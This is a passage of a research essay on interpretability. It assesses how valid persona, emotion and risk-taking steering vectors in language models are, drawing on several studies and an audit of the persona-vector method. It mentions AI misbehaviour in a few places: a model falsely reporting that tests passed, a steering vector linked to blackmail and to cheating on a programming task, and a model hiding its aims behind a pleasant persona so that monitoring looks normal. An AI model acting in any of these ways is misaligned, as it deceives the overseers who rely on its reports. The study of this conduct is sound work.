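Honesty shows why these claims need an extra step. In a typical contrast set, the honest examples mention honesty, come from someone who sounds honest and are true. Elsewhere these properties separate:

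| What the model writes | Honesty as a topic | Honesty of the voice it writes in | The model's own honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A truthful article about a swindler | Low | High | High |
| A swindler's lines in a play that the user asked for | Low | Low | High |
| A report that all tests passed, when it ran none | Absent | High | Low |

The last case is the one that matters most for safety, and a direction for honest topics or honest characters would miss it.

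The evidence so far suggests that persona and emotion vectors mostly represent whichever character the model is voicing. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* extracted one of its "evil" vectors from a model that could only continue text and had not yet been trained as a chatbot, using prompts about a man called Alex who wants to cause harm. Vectors extracted this way also made the finished chatbot's answers more evil. The first usable ones appeared after 0.22% of the model's initial training, long before the model had an assistant character for them to describe.

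Sofroniew and colleagues found much the same for emotions. In dialogues, the model represents the current speaker's emotions with one set of directions and the other party's with another set, nearly at right angles to the first. But the speaker's directions are about the same whether the speaker is the assistant, the user or "Person 1".

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier to tell which of 15 emotions a character had, including when the character hid the emotion or talked about something else. It was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content, and they concluded that the classifier may have learned quirks of its training data.

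Models distinguish to some extent between themselves and others. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built one vector for altruism and another for expecting altruism from others. The second was better at changing what the model predicted another player would do.

Sofroniew and colleagues argue against dismissing their vectors as "just" character simulation, because the model does its work by playing the character of the assistant. That is a good reply if the aim is to predict how the assistant will behave. It does less to address the worry that a model might hide its aims behind a pleasant character, because a vector for the character could look normal while this happened.

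Political views and values raise the same problem. A direction that separates left-wing from right-wing speeches shows that the model can recognise both. To show that the model itself leans left, researchers need its answers when nobody has asked it to speak for a side, and they need to define neutral. Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, make this point about social bias, which they define as the distance from a stated reference. The reference could be equal association with every group or the actual make-up of the workforce, and the same score may indicate bias relative to one but not the other.

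### Four kinds of validity, using risk-taking

Bommasani and Liang borrow their tests of validity from the social sciences. Three of them matter most here, along with discriminant validity, which is not on their list. Risk-taking is the best trait for illustrating all four because Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) measured it in several ways in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*.

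They built directions for risk-taking with nine methods in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models while they filled in two personality questionnaires and while they played two gambling games. In one game the player turns over cards, and in the other the player pumps up a balloon. Each step earns more but risks a loss. An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations beyond the average effect of random directions. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test met that standard:

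| What the direction came from | Games | Questionnaires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions of a person's character | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak, with a median of 1.8 standard deviations |
| Instructions to take risks in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

**Content validity** means that a measure covers the whole concept. People take risks with money, health and dangerous sports, and someone who gambles may still drive carefully. A direction derived from choices in the card game covers only a small part of that range. Directions of this kind kept 7% of their effect when the model played the other game, so "risk-taking" is too broad a name for them.

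Different measures of one concept should also agree, a property called **convergent validity**. The directions from character descriptions overlapped with one another, and most of them changed the questionnaire answers. But they were almost at right angles to the directions from the model's choices, which are also a reasonable way to measure risk-taking. The agreement between descriptions and questionnaires may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because a description such as "seeks thrills and adventure" reads much like a questionnaire item.

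A measure has **discriminant validity** if it does not also track other concepts. Directions derived from instructions seemed to be the only ones that changed both what models said and what they did. But after Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts that matched 12 shortcuts, such as choosing large quantities, these directions kept only 32% of their effect on the games, while directions derived from the model's own choices kept 74%. The instructions had included "Flip as many cards as possible", and much of the effect apparently came from "as many as possible".

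Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad ran a harder test of this kind, using occupations, in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026). Their six roles included a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, who know much the same things. All the roles answered the same questions, most of them outside any one role's field. Over 30 repetitions, every vector was closest to the other vectors for its own role. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a role's vector raised the share of answers in that role by at most 7 percentage points, and a plain instruction did about 20 points better than the vector. In Qwen2.5 7B, the vector raised the share by up to 22.8 points. A vector can therefore be stable and specific to its role but still have little influence on what the model writes.

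**Predictive validity** is whether a measure predicts related outcomes. The directions from character descriptions failed this test. Five methods, including the persona-vector recipe, were used to produce them, and none of the directions had a clear effect on either game in any model. Raising the strength eightfold didn't help. Since random directions are a weak baseline, this is strong evidence that these directions don't affect the model's choices.

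However, persona vectors can change choices in other settings. Sun and Zhang gave Qwen 2.5 7B $100 to share with another player. It gave away $15 on average, and up to $55 with the altruism vector added. In a game where the other player had already betrayed Qwen, the forgiveness vector made its explanations sound more forgiving but made it send less money. It wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. The language model that rated the answers gave them higher scores because of their wording, even though Qwen sent less.

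Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, offer a principle that helps explain such results. A measure predicts an outcome best when both are equally general or equally specific. In one study of people, attitudes to Afrocentric hair predicted participants' judgments of a workplace hair discrimination case better than their general attitudes to Black people did. Morehouse and colleagues therefore advise choosing the bias test that most closely resembles the task of interest. They cover only tests of a model's output, partly because they knew of no strong evidence that bias passes reliably from one level of a model to another.

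Directions built from a model's choices in a game predict its behavior in that game well because they are so specific, which is also why they shouldn't be named after a general trait. Character descriptions give directions general enough for such a name, but these don't predict behavior in the games. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model will trade recklessly should build and test the direction on trades, and call it "reckless trading".

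Kocielnik and colleagues also show that a model's account of itself can be misleading. They combined a direction that changes behaviour with the reverse of one that changes questionnaire answers. In 69% to 89% of these combinations, depending on the model, the model's answers about risk and its actual behaviour moved in opposite directions.

### An audit of persona vectors

We now apply the earlier checks, in order, to one method. The evidence comes mainly from follow-up studies, several of which adapted Chen and colleagues' procedure.

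The recipe can fail to produce a vector. gpt-oss-20b refused to write evil answers when its instructions contained the word "evil", so Zeng and colleagues had nothing to average. *The Assistant Axis* likewise dropped traits whose prompts didn't produce a clear enough difference in the answers. But these filters check the answers rather than the direction, so if a model can act out a nonsense trait well enough to pass the filters, the recipe will return a vector for it.

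As a null baseline, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* shuffled the answers' labels at random and built new vectors from them. These had almost no effect on average, while the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times as large. The paper used only three shuffles for each trait and stage of training, which can show that the typical effect is small but not how often a shuffled vector would match the real one.

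**Choice of prompts.** The same paper's "evil" vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories all worked, but the cosine between any two was below 0.5, so at least a third of randomly oriented activations would score as evil on one and harmless on the other. The vectors also produced different kinds of evil, with more wounded pride from the descriptions vector and more harm in the name of ideals from the dialogues vector. Other choices mattered less. Replacing the model that judged the answers gave nearly the same vectors, with cosines of at least 0.93, and *PERSONA* (2026) found that its vectors worked well whichever language model wrote the prompts.

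**Rival properties**

The "evil" vector could partly encode play-acting, because every answer on the "evil" side comes from a model that is playing a part, while a helpful answer is close to what a chatbot would write anyway. The vector may also overlap with vectors for other traits, since "evil" and "impolite" changed in parallel during training. For risk-taking, removing the 12 shortcuts left about two thirds of the effect that character descriptions had on questionnaires, so wording and format don't explain most of it.

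In the pretraining study, steering with random directions as a control had almost no effect. The study's "evil" vector, built from descriptions, raised the evil score by 11 points out of 100 on matching test prompts, with a standard deviation of 26, so some answers changed far more than others. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used related vectors for the Big Five personality traits and found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode the vectors. In some settings, such as customer service, the model's behavior was hard to change with either prompts or vectors.

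Subtracting a vector is not the same as removing it, but it can still be informative. Subtracting a lot of Sun and Zhang's altruism vector made the model offer more money in two games, which suggests that selfishness is not simply the opposite of altruism in the model. Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions at every layer. Removing the directions found by the other methods reduced the effect of risk descriptions on questionnaires to 38% of its original size. This shows what the steering effect depends on, but not whether the unsteered model uses those directions.

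The evidence on behaviour is conflicting, as the games show. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports that persona scores rose with the level of a trait requested in the system prompt, though only weakly for hallucination, and calls this predictive validity. But the score and the requested level both describe the prompt, so the result shows that the trait is readable. The model's later behaviour would be a better test of prediction.

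| Check | Status | What would complete it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible answers | Partly done | Run the recipe on nonsense traits |
| Null baseline | Done, on a small scale | Hundreds of shuffles, for readings as well as steering |
| Choice of prompts | Done | Report how often vectors from different prompts disagree about the same text |
| Rival properties | Partly done | Compare "evil" with vectors for play-acting, rudeness and villains in fiction |
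| Steering controls | Partly done | Match vectors by their side effects, as SteerCheck does, and report answers that move the wrong way |
| Removal | Partly done | Remove the vector from an unsteered model, then train a new probe |
| Behaviour | Done, with conflicting results | Test choices that have consequences, in the setting where people will use the model |

According to this audit, "evil" can be read from a model's activations and used to change what the model writes. It is not yet clear how specific this signal is or whether models rely on it in ordinary use, and a high score does not show that a model is evil.

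### Have the names outrun the measurements?

Defenders of these names for vectors have evidence that embedding researchers rarely had, such as the effect of the "desperate" vector on blackmail. Persona vectors from early in a model's training also still steer the finished chatbot. And monitoring further training with a persona vector is useful only if a shift along the vector predicts how the trained model will behave, so researchers who use one this way commit themselves to that prediction.

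Bommasani and Liang found that the internal representations of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, were more biased than its training text, but the extra bias did not appear in the text the model generated.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that the term "functional emotions" claims too much. In their view, emotions have two functions, interpreting a situation in its context and reorganising how a person thinks and acts. When someone is frightened, for example, their attention narrows, they make decisions faster, and these changes last for a while.

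On the first function, they grant that Claude picks up emotional significance flexibly. But they argue that a consistent vector for each emotion looks more like knowledge of a concept than like an emotion, because brain imaging has not found a consistent pattern for each emotion in people. This objection is not strong, because a language model might store emotions more consistently than a brain does and still use them the same way. The response to the Tylenol dose is also the kind of sensitivity to context that they ask for.

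Their second objection, which is harder to answer, is that Claude's vectors change what it writes without reorganising how it processes anything, and that the structure of the computation is the same every time. But even with a fixed structure, how much a model attends to each earlier word depends on its activations. Adding the "afraid" vector could therefore narrow its attention to threats, and researchers could measure whether it does. As for duration, Sofroniew and colleagues themselves found no lasting emotional state. They reply that a language model may have no use for a state that stays active, since it can look back at earlier text whenever it needs to.

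Part of this dispute is about what "functional" means. Sofroniew and colleagues have good evidence if it means that a representation becomes active in the right situations and affects behaviour as the emotion would. They don't have good evidence of a sustained change across the whole system, so if "functional" requires one, "emotion concept" would be a safer name.

Whether the "desperate" vector represents desperation is a separate question. When the vector made Claude cheat on a programming task, Sofroniew and colleagues saw no clear signs of desperation in what it wrote. They take this as evidence that emotions can affect behavior without showing in the text. It also means that the evidence linking the vector to desperation comes from the stories used to produce it and the other situations that activate it. Desperate characters are usually in a hurry and out of good options, and either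 might lead to cheating. One test would be to build a vector from stories about people who are short of time but calm, and see whether it also makes the model cheat.
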